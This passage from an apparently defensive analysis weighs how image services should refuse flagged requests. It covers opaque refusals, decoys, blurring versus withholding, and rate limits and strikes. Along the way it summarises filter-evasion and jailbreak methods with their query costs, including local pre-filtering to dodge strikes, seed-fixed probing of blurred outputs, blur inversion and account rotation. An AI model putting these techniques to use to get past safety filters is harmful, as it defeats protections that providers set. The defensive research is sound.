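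*Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) describes a way to get a more useful signal by asking the model to compare two candidate inputs. The attack needs only the model's written answers, not the probabilities behind them. It targets models that interpret pictures and answer in words, not image generators. In one test, the attacker alters a picture until the model no longer recognises the object in it.

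A chat service that both discusses and edits pictures might give an attacker similar help. Even if the provider made its refusals opaque, an attacker could still ask the chat model to compare two versions of an upload, if the provider allowed such questions. The answers would be useful only if the chat model and the input check judged pictures in similar ways. An editing tool that returned only a picture or a refusal would not provide these comparisons.

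### How many of the queries would count as violations?

When a provider gives strikes, the number of flagged queries matters more than the total. A 25-query search could earn an account up to 20 strikes if the service blocks 20 queries, but at most 3 if it blocks 3 and delivers 21 wrong pictures before the right one. The published averages don't separate these cases, so SneakyPrompt's average of 24.5 queries on DALL·E 2 could include anything from a few flagged queries to more than 20.

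The counts also leave out the effect of losing an account. Chen and colleagues exclude rate limits and account abuse. Dong and colleagues assume that the attacker can make only a limited number of queries, and Zhang and colleagues note that repeated attempts may be easier to monitor, but neither group's results include suspensions. The tests on DALL·E and GPT-Image-2 used live services, but the success rates don't show how long an ordinary account would have lasted under the same queries.

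For TYPO, the published figures at least set an upper limit on the average number of flagged queries before success. On GPT-Image-2, it sent 2.61 queries per request and succeeded 95% of the time. Since each search stops at its first success, about 1.66 queries per request were unsuccessful. Some of those returned a picture that wasn't harmful enough, so the average number flagged must be lower than 1.66.

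TYPO keeps this number down by checking each prompt with a free safety filter on the attacker's computer. It rewrites any prompt that fails and discards it if the new version also fails. Without this step, the attack sent an average of 3.48 queries per request and succeeded on 93% of requests, so 2.55 queries per request were unsuccessful. The local check therefore removed about a third of the queries that could have led to a strike.

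## How much does an uninformative refusal slow an attack?

An uninformative refusal slows an attack because the attacker needs more queries to learn the same thing. The number of extra queries depends on what the provider withholds. The provider can remove scores, then the category and stage, until the reply shows only whether the service blocked the query. It can reveal even less by making replies ambiguous or false. Much of the evidence on these levels of feedback comes from related systems, such as classifiers that label pictures and chatbots with filters like those of image services.

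### Without a score

An attacker who sees a score can tell whether a change helped, even when the service still blocks the request. Suppose a request needs five changes to pass, and the attacker has ten options for each, of which one works. With score feedback, the attacker can find the right options one change at a time, in at most 50 queries. With decision feedback, every attempt gets the same refusal until all five changes are right, so the attacker may have to try as many as 100,000 combinations. Real searches are rarely that hard, as SneakyPrompt's short searches showed, because many wordings get past a filter.

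*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested an attack that slightly changes a picture's pixels to make a classifier mislabel it. The attack used the scores the classifier reported to guide these changes. The classifier labelled all 1,000 test pictures correctly before the attack, but only 1.6% of them after up to 2,500 queries on each picture.

A provider that wants to keep publishing scores can distort them. Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, added random noise to a classifier's scores whenever its confidence was below 0.3. Ordinary users rarely send such borderline pictures, but an attacker's search has to pass through them. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the noise cut the success rates of four score-based attacks from at least 96% to between 0% and 8%, while the classifier lost about 1% of its accuracy. However,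 the attacks ran on their default settings, so they were not adapted to the noise.

Adaptation can undo a distortion. An earlier defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, makes progress look like failure. Let L be the margin by which the classifier prefers the correct label, which the attacker wants to push below zero. The simplest version of the defence reports:

reported margin = 2τ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L

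Here τ is the width of an interval, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1, and a true margin of 1 appears as 5. This reversal kept the classifier's accuracy at 73.4% against a standard attack. Fu and colleagues then had the attack reverse direction whenever it got stuck, and accuracy fell to 22.2%.

Their own defence breaks each interval into narrow bands. The reported margin rises with the true margin in some bands and falls as it rises in others, so an attacker can't reliably tell from the reported margin which way the true one moved. Accuracy stayed at 60.9% or higher against all four versions of the attack they tried. But the defence never changes the label, so it has no effect on attacks that use only the label.

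### Without the stage

When refusals from the prompt filter and the image checker look the same, the attacker cannot tell whether to change the wording or the picture.

Suppose an attacker has ten possible wordings and ten possible picture compositions, and only one of each will pass. If a refusal shows which stage blocked the request, the attacker can find the right wording first and then the right composition, which takes 10 queries on average and 19 at most. If it doesn't, the attacker may have to try all 100 combinations, and needs about 50 queries on average.

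*Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MIND, an attack that sorts a service's replies into five types: a refused prompt, a blocked picture, a harmless substitute, a forbidden picture that doesn't match the request, and a success. MIND uses these replies to estimate how far the service relies on checking words or pictures, then chooses its next wording accordingly. On SDXL, a downloadable image model, it succeeded with 97.9% of 95 sexual prompts and needed 14.3 queries on average. When the researchers reduced its feedback to yes-or-no signals, it succeeded with 84.2% and needed 23.4 queries, or 63% more.

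In that test, the researchers made the attacker's own analysis cruder, including its analysis of the images the generator returned, but no provider withheld any information. An attacker facing opaque refusals could still study those images in full, so the real delay might be smaller than in the test.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested how much it helps an attacker to know where a query failed, using a chatbot with an input filter and an output filter. An existing attack never got a harmful answer past both filters. Their new attack used this information to work on one part at a time and succeeded with 71% of requests. A transfer attack, prepared on a different set of filters, succeeded with 33%. The gap does not cleanly measure the value of the information, because the two attacks differed in other ways and the researchers had chosen the text for the transfer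 attack by testing it on the target's separate parts.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, for example by having the chatbot itself write them. They also suggest running every query through all the stages, even if an early stage flags it, so that an attacker learns nothing from the response time. On an image service, this would mean generating a picture for every blocked prompt and throwing it away.

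Even if a refusal doesn't show which stage produced it, an attacker could often work that out by repeating the request, because the prompt filter gets the same text each time while the image checker gets a new picture. If a fifth of the pictures from some wording would pass, the chance of 14 refusals in a row is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. After 14 refusals, the attacker can therefore be fairly sure that either the prompt filter is responsible or the wording's pass rate is below a fifth. If refusals showed the stage, the attacker could have identified the filter after one.

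### Without the rest of the batch

A service that makes several pictures at once can return only the ones that pass the checker, or block the whole batch if any picture is flagged. Suppose an attacker requests four pictures, and each passes with probability 0.2. If the service returns the pictures that pass, the attacker's chance of receiving at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If one flag blocks the batch, all four have to pass, and the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

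The strict rule also refuses some honest users' batches. If each picture passes with probability 0.98, all four pass 0.98⁴ ≈ 92% of the time, so the service refuses about 8% of these batches.

| Rule | Attacker's requests that return a picture | Attacker's average requests until the first picture | Honest user's requests that return nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pictures, survivors returned | 59% | 1.7 | Under 0.001% |
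| Four pictures, one flag blocks all | 0.16% | 625 | 8% |
| One picture per request | 20% | 5 | 2% |

As the last row shows, an attacker who can request one picture at a time can easily get round the strict rule, needing 5 requests instead of 625. The rule then only removes the advantage of large batches, which would otherwise cut the number to 1.7. To get the full effect, a provider would have to make four pictures for every request, even when the user wanted one.

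The strict rule also hides the attacker's progress. Suppose a new wording raises the pass rate from 0.2 to 0.4. If the service returns the pictures that pass, the attacker receives an average of 1.6 per batch instead of 0.8, and would notice after several batches. Under the strict rule, the share of batches delivered rises from 0.16% to 2.6%, so nearly every reply is still a refusal.

These figures assume that the pictures in a batch pass or fail independently, but pictures from the same wording probably have much in common. In the extreme case, where a fifth of the attacker's wordings always pass and the rest never do, both rules deliver 20% of the batches.

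### With only a yes or no

An attacker who can no longer see scores, categories, stages or partial batches can still see whether each request was refused. They can also study any image the service returns.

Plain refusals can also guide a search. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examined successful attacks on a chatbot's input filter by PAIR, a program in which one language model keeps rewriting a request to another. Of these attacks, 12% succeeded on the first attempt, 26% by the second, 36% by the third, 80% by the fourth and all by the fifth.

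The final 100% means little, because the researchers counted only attacks that succeeded. The timing of those successes suggests that the requests improved as the program learned from its refusals, since 44% of the successes came on the fourth attempt. If rewriting had not improved the odds, the first attempt would have produced the most successes, because fewer searches would remain at each later one.

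### Noisy replies

A provider could also make some of its answers wrong by flipping each one with probability r. A wording that passes with probability p then appears to pass with probability r + (1 − 2r)p, so the difference between two wordings' apparent pass rates is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2r. Because the number of queries needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, the attacker needs roughly 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many queries. That is 1.6 times as many at r = 0.1, 4 times at r = 0.25 and 25 times at r = 0.4. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives the same factor for the number of examples needed to train a classifier when some labels are wrong.

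A safety filter can't get the full benefit of this formula. It can turn some passes into refusals, but turning a refusal into a pass would mean delivering a forbidden picture. An attacker who receives a picture therefore still learns that its wording can pass. If the filter falsely refuses a quarter of passes (r = 0.25), an attacker whose wording always passes the real checks would need 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.3, attempts on average to receive a picture. Such a wording would be refused twice in a row only 6% of the time, so the attacker could drop any wording after two refusals with little risk of losing one that works. The service would also refuse a quarter of the legitimate requests it should have accepted.

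An attacker can overcome noise by repeating a query if the provider draws new noise each time. *ADS-C* (2026), a defence for classifiers, instead fixes the noise for each input, so repeating a query returns the same answer. However, this means that some inputs always get the wrong answer. On an image service, a user whose request was falsely refused would get the same refusal until they reworded it. An attacker could also reword a request, and even a trivial change might produce new noise.

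Noise hinders an attacker more when queries are scarce. *CREDIT* (2026), which deals with people who copy a model by querying it, makes this point for a fixed number of queries, q. Sending each query m times leaves only q/m different ones. An attacker with 100 queries who sends each one four times can test 25 wordings.

### Substitutes and decoys

An attacker who receives a harmless substitute picture can't tell whether a safety measure changed it or the generator misunderstood the wording. MIND succeeded with 80% to 100% of sexual prompts against single filters on an older version of Stable Diffusion. It succeeded with 26% to 61% against four methods that make the generator itself draw something safer. The ambiguity may explain only part of that difference, since these methods also make the generator less able to draw forbidden content.

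A decoy goes further and imitates success, so that the attacker stops searching. Zhao and colleagues built ProAct, a defence of this kind for chatbots. Whenever the chatbot refuses a request, another language model writes a reply that looks harmful but contains nothing useful, such as a meaningless string presented as coded instructions. A separate evaluator sends the decoy back for revision if it isn't convincing.

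The researchers tested ProAct with four attack programs and six chatbot models. The average fall in attack success ranged from 11 percentage points on GPT-5-mini, which was already hard to attack, to 61 on Qwen-7B. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of the attack program X-Teaming fell from 77% to 13% against GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 99% to 64% against Qwen-32B. In one comparison, using a stronger model to write the decoys reduced attack success from 35% to 19%.

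Decoys could also mislead innocent people. ProAct responds to every refusal, including mistaken ones, so a nurse whose question the chatbot wrongly refused would receive nonsense that looked like forbidden material, and might believe it. ProAct didn't lower the chatbots' scores on a test of following instructions, but that test contains ordinary tasks and doesn't measure the effect on people whose requests are wrongly refused.

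Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoneyTrap*, describe a system that answers suspicious requests with vague replies that seem promising, to waste the attacker's time instead of ending the search. They report that, compared with existing defences, it lowered attack success by 69% on average and raised their measure of the attacker's wasted resources by 149%. They tested it on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all of which are now old.

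Much depends on whether the attacker expects a decoy. The attack programs in the ProAct tests kept their original settings and stopped at the first apparent success. A person who tried to decode the string would discover the trick and could start again. *AgentSnare* (2026) tested a decoy system for websites under attack by AI agents. When the attacker was looking for decoys, one measure of protection fell from 96.5% to 77.6%, though the decoys delayed and diverted it at least as well as they did an unsuspecting attacker.

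Decoys would be harder to use on an image service, because a person can see at a glance that the picture is wrong. They might still work against an automated search that accepts any picture above a similarity threshold. But a decoy that a nudity or gore detector would flag might have to look uncomfortably like the pictures the provider forbids.

### One bit can be enough

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) that it had beaten two text classifiers when the only feedback was whether a query had been flagged. It used about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifier and about 800,000 against OpenAI's, on accounts exempt from bans.

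The classifiers' opaque refusals made the search long, but the queries cost only about $330 for Anthropic's classifier and $210 for OpenAI's. When each query costs a twentieth of a cent, as it did with Anthropic's classifier, an attacker can afford the many extra queries that opaque refusals require. However, developing the method also took AISI months of expert work.

A provider therefore needs a second measure that raises c. If it limited an account to 1,000 queries a day, 660,000 queries would take that account almost two years. Closing accounts after repeated flags might end the search much sooner. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind AISI's announcement, predicts that the flags would lead to account bans on many systems under realistic conditions. Strong random variation in a classifier's answers might raise N further,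 but the paper did not test this.

The same reasoning applies to the much shorter searches against image generators. MIND needed nine more queries on average when the feedback was cruder. An attacker paying a few cents per picture would hardly notice the extra queries unless some of them counted against the account.

### Is this security through obscurity?

Security engineers distrust "security through obscurity", meaning defences that depend on keeping a design secret, because secrets leak and attackers discover them by experiment. The reversed scores described above protected the classifier well until someone tried reversing the attack. Fu and colleagues think designers often make the mistake of assuming that an attacker doesn't know about the defence or won't adapt to it. A provider could make the same mistake by relying on opaque refusals to cover for a weak filter.

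An opaque refusal withholds the reason for the refusal, but the system's design can still be public. Many login pages show "the username or password is wrong" without specifying which. This practice is widely known, and knowing about it doesn't help a thief guess either one.

A useful test is whether a measure would still work if the provider announced it. Identical refusals and blocking a whole batch for one flagged picture both pass. Noise that depends on a secret number passes as long as the number stays secret, and the provider can replace it if it leaks. Reversed scores fail, and decoys pass only in part because attackers who expect them will check their results more carefully.

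McKenzie and colleagues also urge companies not to release their filters, or closely related ones, because attackers could use them to prepare transfer attacks. This advice is closer to real security through obscurity. The secrecy may help, but a company can't replace a leaked filter as easily as a leaked password.

Opaque refusals also hinder outside researchers who look for weaknesses to report. Davies and colleagues warn that weak attack methods can give defenders false confidence. A test slowed by uninformative replies could do the same, because a low success rate might reflect the tester's lack of feedback more than the filter's strength. A provider can reduce this problem by giving trusted testers more detailed replies and, as in AISI's tests, accounts that it will not ban.

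## Is it safer to blur a flagged image or to withhold it?

Withholding a flagged image is safer than blurring it. The image checker flags a picture after it has been generated, so the service can return a blurred version, a plain black or grey image, a fixed placeholder such as a "picture unavailable" card, or nothing. A blurred version gives an attacker the same information as a refusal, plus part of the picture. How much safer withholding is depends on the strength of the blur, but blurring helps some people whose pictures broke no rule.

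### What services do now

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, says in a help article that its filter either blurs a flagged image or prevents its generation. According to the *StabilityAI REST API*, the technical reference for its hosted models, a developer whose request is flagged gets an error and pays nothing. If the request passes but the picture breaks the rules, the developer gets a blurred picture labelled CONTENT_FILTERED.

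Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool, also blurred very explicit results when it launched, according to the newsletter The AI Man. xAI's *Model Capabilities* now describes a flag that shows developers whether an image passed moderation. The sample code prints the image's URL if it passed, and otherwise a message that moderation filtered it. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that app users were getting "Content Moderated" notices when they tried to edit images, even with harmless prompts. By May 1 some users could edit again, but not consistently.

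Ideogram's hosted service also gives each picture a safety flag and a web address. Ideogram's API reference does not explain what the address leads to if the picture is unsafe. Ideogram publishes a downloadable version of its model too, and Ideogram's *Safety* states that the accompanying software rejects flagged pictures before returning them. In a version that volunteers converted for Apple computers, a blocked picture arrives as a flat grey image. mflux-community's *Ideogram 4 — mflux (int8)* warns that users can easily mistake this for a broken model.

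Black images cause similar confusion. The image-editing service Claid has a help page, *I received a plain black image as an output*, that tells users only that the filter may have detected forbidden content and that they can try changing the prompt. When the image company Bria blocks a picture, it sends an error if the developer is waiting for a single picture, or an empty file if the developer collects results later.

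### What a blurred picture tells an attacker

A blurred image shows that the prompt passed the prompt filter. A black image shows the same thing if the service sends black images only for flagged images and returns an error for flagged prompts.

Unlike a black image, a blurred one also shows roughly what the generator drew. Suppose the attacker from the earlier example uses disguised words to ask for the banned cat on a windowsill. The image checker flags the result, and the blurred version shows a dark upright shape against a bright rectangle. The attacker can tell that the generator probably understood the request. The blur may also preserve the colours, the layout and the cat's pose.

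The search programs described earlier get no picture to score when the service blocks a query, and neither does *Reason2Attack* (2025), another attack on image generators. If the service blurred flagged pictures instead, a program could score those too. Let G(x) be the picture that the generator draws for wording x, r a reference picture of what the attacker wants, and B the blur. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, a rough score is:

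score(x) = 1 − average difference in brightness between B(G(x)) and B(r)

Suppose the blur reduces each image to four regions, and the blurred reference has brightness values of 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3. One wording gives 0.5 in every region, so the average difference is 0.25 and the score is 0.75. Another gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4, for a score of 0.95. The attacker would keep the second wording, even though the service flagged both.

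This score can be wrong, since a dark cushion on the windowsill might score as high as a cat. It also doesn't show how close a picture came to passing the image checker, so the attacker still learns about the checker only from its yes-or-no decisions. But the attacker can now drop wordings that have drifted from the subject.

Stability AI's replies also include the seed, a number that sets the random starting point for a picture, and users can choose it themselves. An attacker could therefore keep the seed fixed, change one word of the prompt and see how the blurred picture changes, with less random variation. For the downloadable Ideogram model, mflux-community found that two runs with the same seed gave identical pictures. Leaving the seed out of flagged replies would not help against an attacker who had chosen it.

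### Can a program see through the blur?

An attacker can guide a search with a program that recognises what a blurred picture shows. A program that restores the picture does more damage, because it gives the attacker the forbidden image without further searching.

The usual method, Gaussian blurring, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. In exact arithmetic, this spreads the information out without destroying it. Real software rounds the results, which loses some detail. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, tested whether enough remains to undo the blur. Their program starts with random noise, blurs it, compares the result with the blurred picture y, and adjusts the noise to reduce the difference. After repeating this thousands of times, it arrives at an estimate of the original:

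x* = the picture x that minimises ‖y − B(x)‖

The Meta researchers used digits and licence plates instead of trying to identify real people. They measured how often a text-reading program read them correctly before and after restoration. The blur radius sets how far the averaging spreads, and the table gives it as a share of the picture's diagonal.

| Pictures | Blur radius | Read correctly while blurred | Read correctly after restoration |
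|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1/10 | 47.8% | 79.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 1/7 | 12.9% | 58.8% |
| House-number digits | 1/10 | 56.8% | 84.2% |
| House-number digits | 1/7 | 29.6% | 55.4% |
| Licence plates, per character | 1/50 | 35% | 88% |
| Licence plates, per character | 1/40 | 26% | 60% |

On a square image 1,024 pixels wide, a blur radius of one-tenth of the diagonal would be about 145 pixels, which looks like a very heavy blur. These results don't show that a program could restore a whole scene blurred that heavily, because digits are simple shapes and the attacker in these tests knew exactly which software and settings had produced the blur. Someone attacking an image service would have to guess both, though many services probably use the same few public software libraries.

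Attempted restoration did not improve accuracy on pixelated images, in which each block of the picture is replaced with its average colour. With the house-number digits reduced to a four-by-four grid of blocks, accuracy was 25.9% both before and after restoration. Many different originals produce the same blocks, so the program can't determine which one is correct.

Recognising an obscured image is easier than restoring it. When Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a program on obscured digits, it correctly read 95.8% of handwritten digits under the heavier blur and 83.5% under four-by-four pixelation. For house numbers, it read 72% and 55.1%. When the house numbers were reduced to a single block of colour, accuracy fell to 19.6%, close to chance. A black box contains no information about what it covers, so a program can neither recognise nor restore the image beneath it.

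Older experiments on faces and objects found the same weakness. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) blurred photographs of 40 people with YouTube's face-blurring tool and trained a program on some of the blurred images. The program then named the right person in 57.75% of the others, against 2.5% for random guessing, although the researchers themselves could not recognise anyone.

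Their test on small pictures of animals and vehicles is closer to what a prompt search needs, because the program only had to decide which of ten kinds of object each picture showed. It was right 89.6% of the time on the originals, 54% when pixelation left 16 coloured squares and 31.8% when it left four. Random guessing would have been right 10% of the time, so even four squares of colour would give a search program a weak signal. These figures come from simple programs in 2016, so current programs would probably do better.

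A provider that blurs flagged images should scale the blur to the size of the picture. *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026), a software package for hiding faces, averages over an area 51 pixels wide by default. That might cover most of a small face, but it spans only 5% of a picture 1,024 pixels wide.

### Blurring on the server and in the browser

These experiments assume that the user receives only the blurred file. Some websites instead send the full picture and have the user's browser blur it, often with a button to reveal it. Blurring in the browser can spare users an unwelcome sight, but it doesn't stop an attacker, because anyone can open the file directly and see the original.

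Some APIs, such as the one from the image platform Leonardo, return flagged images and let developers decide whether to show them to users. Leonardo's *Guide to Handling Not Safe for Work Image Generation (NSFW)* explains that the API blocks flagged prompts by default, with an error that names the offending word. For images, it returns a web address and a flag for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. An attacker with a developer account could therefore see flagged images in full, and would only need to get past the prompt filter.

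To avoid this, the provider has to blur the picture on its own computers and send only the blurred version. It also has to keep the original away from any web address the user could find or guess, and remove the small preview copy that some image files contain.

### What blurring gives an honest user

A blurred picture can show a user that the flag was wrong. If the nurse's wound diagram comes back as a pale page with a small red patch, she can guess that the checker mistook the red for gore. She could then ask for a line drawing or report the error. Stability AI asks users to report such mistakes, with the prompt, through its support site, and it does not charge for pictures it blurred by mistake.

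Blurring can also show the user that a flag was correct. A generator sometimes draws nudity that nobody asked for, and the user could tell from a blur dominated by skin tones why the image was flagged, without having to see it clearly. The user might still object to a strike, since the prompt was harmless.

A blur that hides enough from an attacker may also hide what an honest user needs to see. In *Unfair Content Flag & Loss of Credits for Ketchup Image Generation* (2025), a user of Adobe's image generator complained that it had flagged an advertisement as gore. The picture showed a person laughing inside a cyclone of ketchup, which the user had made almost orange so that nobody would mistake it for blood. A heavy blur would have shown a reddish swirl around a face, and the user could hardly have told from that whether it was ketchup or blood.

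Some complaints are mainly about money. In *Charged for banned images not requested* (2024), a user described paying for five blocked pictures in a month without being able to see or download them. Blurring doesn't solve this problem either. In December 2023, Font Bundles' *Navigating AI Image Generators* acknowledged that the company's blur filter sometimes misread harmless prompts, which affected users' credits. A refund would help these users without revealing anything about the picture.

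An appeal doesn't require the user to see the picture either. A provider can keep the original, give the user a request number and have an employee review the original. Stability AI already attaches an identifier to its errors for use in support requests. According to its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, human moderators review flagged prompts and images, and the company sends users its enforcement decisions in writing and lets them appeal.

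The table compares the replies.

| Reply to a flagged picture | What an attacker learns | Use to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Full picture, hidden in the browser | Everything | Can check the flag fully |
| Light blur from the server | Stage, subject, layout, colours and pose; possibly the original, after restoration | Can often see whether the flag was wrong |
| A few large blocks of colour | Stage, rough layout and colours | Can seldom judge the flag |
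| Black image or fixed placeholder | Stage, unless flagged prompts get the same reply | May mistake it for a fault |
| Error with a request number | Stage, unless flagged prompts get the same error | Knows what happened and can ask for a review |

The error with a request number is the best of these choices for a provider worried about repeated probing, provided someone reviews the appeals. It gives the attacker no part of the picture and avoids the confusion of a black or grey image. Blurring makes more sense where most flagged pictures are only mildly unsuitable and restoring one would do little harm.

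### How to measure the difference

No published study appears to have compared how often attacks succeed when a service blurs flagged images with how often they succeed when it withholds them. A direct test would run the same search program against the same generator and filters, and change only the reply to a flagged image. The replies could include an error, a light blur, a heavy blur and pixelation at several block sizes. Researchers would have to adapt the program to use the blurred images, since a program that scores every flagged image as zero would gain nothing from them.

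The test should count total and flagged queries per success, including those in failed searches. If withholding reduced the success rate from 70% to 60%, researchers would need about 360 independent searches under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They could avoid producing disturbing pictures by using a harmless rule, such as the ban on cats.

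Researchers could use the same pictures to measure how much blurring helps honest users. Volunteers would look at blurred versions of correctly and wrongly flagged pictures and say which flags were mistakes. If there is a blur strength at which people can spot the mistakes but the search program gains little, a provider could use it. The 2016 face experiment gives some reason to doubt that such a strength exists, because the program in that experiment recognised people whom the researchers could not.

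## How much do rate limits and strikes add to the cost of an attack?

Rate limits and strikes can make a long search unaffordable, but they may add only a few dollars to a short one. Rate limits apply to every query, while strikes count only flagged ones. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, combine both effects in one formula:

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

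Q_total is the number of queries, and Q_flagged is the number that are flagged. The base cost c₀ applies to every query and includes the price of a picture and the wait for it, so rate limits raise it. The extra cost c_flagged applies only to flagged queries and is mainly the risk of losing the account, so strikes raise it.

Most research on attacks treats all queries as equally costly. Athalye and colleagues, who showed that many published defences were easy to break, argued against artificially limiting an attacker's computing power, for example to a few thousand attempts. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) object that a classifier is usually a small part of a larger system, whose owner can notice a large number of strange queries and respond. The disagreement is partly about what a test should measure. A test with unlimited queries measures how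 strong a filter is on its own, while the formula estimates the cost of beating it on a service whose provider monitors accounts.

### Flagged queries as broken eggs

Debenedetti and colleagues measured how many flagged queries come from five existing attacks, all of which search over pixels using only the classifier's label. They ran the attacks on ordinary photographs and counted a query as flagged whenever the classifier still gave the original label. Similarly, if someone were trying to hide nudity from a nudity detector, every picture in which the detector still recognised nudity would be flagged.

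| Attack | Share flagged | Flagged queries | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| RayS, limiting the change to any one pixel | 74% | 244 | 328 |
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| OPT | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |
| HopSkipJump, limiting the change to any one pixel | 50% | 1,789 | 3,591 |

The shares are high partly because many attacks use binary search. The attacker has one version of a picture that passes and one that the classifier flags. The quickest way to find the point between them where the decision changes is to test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the change, and repeat. About half of these tests are flagged.

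The researchers compare this search to a puzzle about dropping eggs from a building to find the highest floor an egg can survive. With plenty of eggs, halving the remaining range of floors each time takes the fewest drops. Someone with a single egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time until it breaks. Someone with two eggs can go up in large steps until one breaks, then return to the last safe floor and climb from there one floor at a time. For N floors, this takes at most about 2√N drops.

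A broken egg stands for a flagged query. The table shows roughly how much effort each method would take on average in a building of 1,000 floors, counting each unflagged query as one unit.

| Method | Unflagged | Flagged | Cost if a flagged query costs 1 | Cost if it costs 100 | Cost if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 5 | 5 | 10 | 505 | 5,005 |
| Large steps, then small | 32 | 2 | 34 | 232 | 2,032 |
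| One floor at a time | 500 | 1 | 501 | 600 | 1,500 |

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned four of the attacks along these lines and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. OPT had the largest cut, from 4,975 flagged queries to 686, but needed about 350 times as many unflagged ones. The redesigned HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a third to almost half but needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. The researchers conclude that this trade-off is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs about 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one.

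The trade-off was much better for RayS. Its redesigned version needed less than half as many flagged queries, but two to three times as many unflagged ones. Another version took large steps and then small ones, and stopped measuring once it had found a big enough improvement. It cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.77 and also used 8% fewer unflagged queries than the original. The original was not designed to avoid flags, so some flagged queries could be eliminated without adding unflagged ones.

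### A test on a commercial nudity detector

The researchers also tried RayS on a commercial service that rates pictures from 1 to 5 for nudity or adult content. They used 200 pictures and counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a flag. The standard attack needed 225 queries to reach a given level of distortion, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The redesigned attack needed 311 queries, and the detector flagged 79. It used 86 more queries but drew 93 fewer flags, so it would cost less overall even if each flag added only the cost of one extra query.

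To convert these flags into accounts, Debenedetti and colleagues used Meta's policy of restricting an account for a day after seven violations. An attacker who replaced each account at that point would need about 25 accounts (172/7) for the standard attack and about 12 (79/7) for the redesigned one. Meta's 30-day restriction comes only after ten violations, so an attacker who waited out the one-day restriction and changed accounts at ten would need 18 accounts for the standard attack and 8 for the redesigned one.

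These numbers of accounts are calculations, because the detector's provider did not punish anyone. Its customers pay it to check pictures for nudity, so it expects to receive such pictures. The detector also took images directly, while most attacks on hosted generators search for words. The egg puzzle fits words less well, because replacing a single word can take a prompt from harmless to forbidden, while a picture can go from passing to flagged in a thousand tiny steps. An attacker can still start with mild wording and move gradually towards the limit, but the steps are uneven and the generator's output is partly random.

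Attackers who search for prompts can reduce the number of flagged queries in other ways. For example, TYPO runs a free filter on the attacker's own computer, which removed about a third of the queries that could have led to a strike. Attacks on text can therefore also become stealthier, though the factors of 1.5 to 7.3 apply only to attacks on pixels.

### When unflagged queries also cost something

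The redesigned attacks give almost no weight to unflagged queries. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) use the social network X to show how a daily limit can make this a mistake. An X account can make up to 2,400 posts a day, and they assume that X suspends an account after ten violations. A stealthy attack with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones would lose 10 accounts to suspensions. If the attacker also opened a new account whenever one reached its daily limit, the unflagged queries would require about 400 more accounts. Sending them all from a single account would take more than a year.

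Rate limits and strikes work better together than alone. If a provider only counts strikes, an attacker can switch to a search that makes many harmless-looking queries and few flagged ones. If it only limits the rate, the attacker can use whichever search needs the fewest queries, even if many of them are flagged.

Salmani and colleagues' method adjusts to any ratio, c*, of the cost of a flagged query to that of an unflagged one. Its search tests a point 1/(c* + 1) of the way from the passing picture to the flagged one, which is the midpoint when the costs are equal. When a flagged query costs nine times as much, the point is a tenth of the way along, so most tests pass. Attacks also use many queries to sample pictures around a point and decide which direction to move in. The new method takes these samples from further inside the passing region and gives the rarer flagged results more weight.

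When flagged queries cost 1,000 times as much as unflagged ones, ordinary halving cost about 2.5 times as much as the adjusted search. The researchers then gave the original and adjusted attacks the same total budget and compared how much each had to change the picture, since a smaller change is harder to notice. When flagged queries cost twice as much as unflagged ones, the adjustment reduced HopSkipJump's change by only 5% in one test, but at a ratio of 1,000 it reduced the change by nearly half.

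Salmani and colleagues tested image classifiers, using costs they chose themselves. They suggest that the search could also improve attacks on chatbots, but note that the method is hard to transfer because prompts change in discrete steps.

### Which rules do services enforce?

Image services describe their penalties in general terms. Runway suspends accounts that make "too many" blocked requests and lets their owners appeal by email. Under its *Content Moderation Policy*, Luma AI will block accounts that "accumulate" triggers for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. The video generator Vidu may suspend an account for repeated violations, which explicitly include resubmitting a flagged input. An attacker who repeats a flagged prompt hoping for a different result would break that rule.

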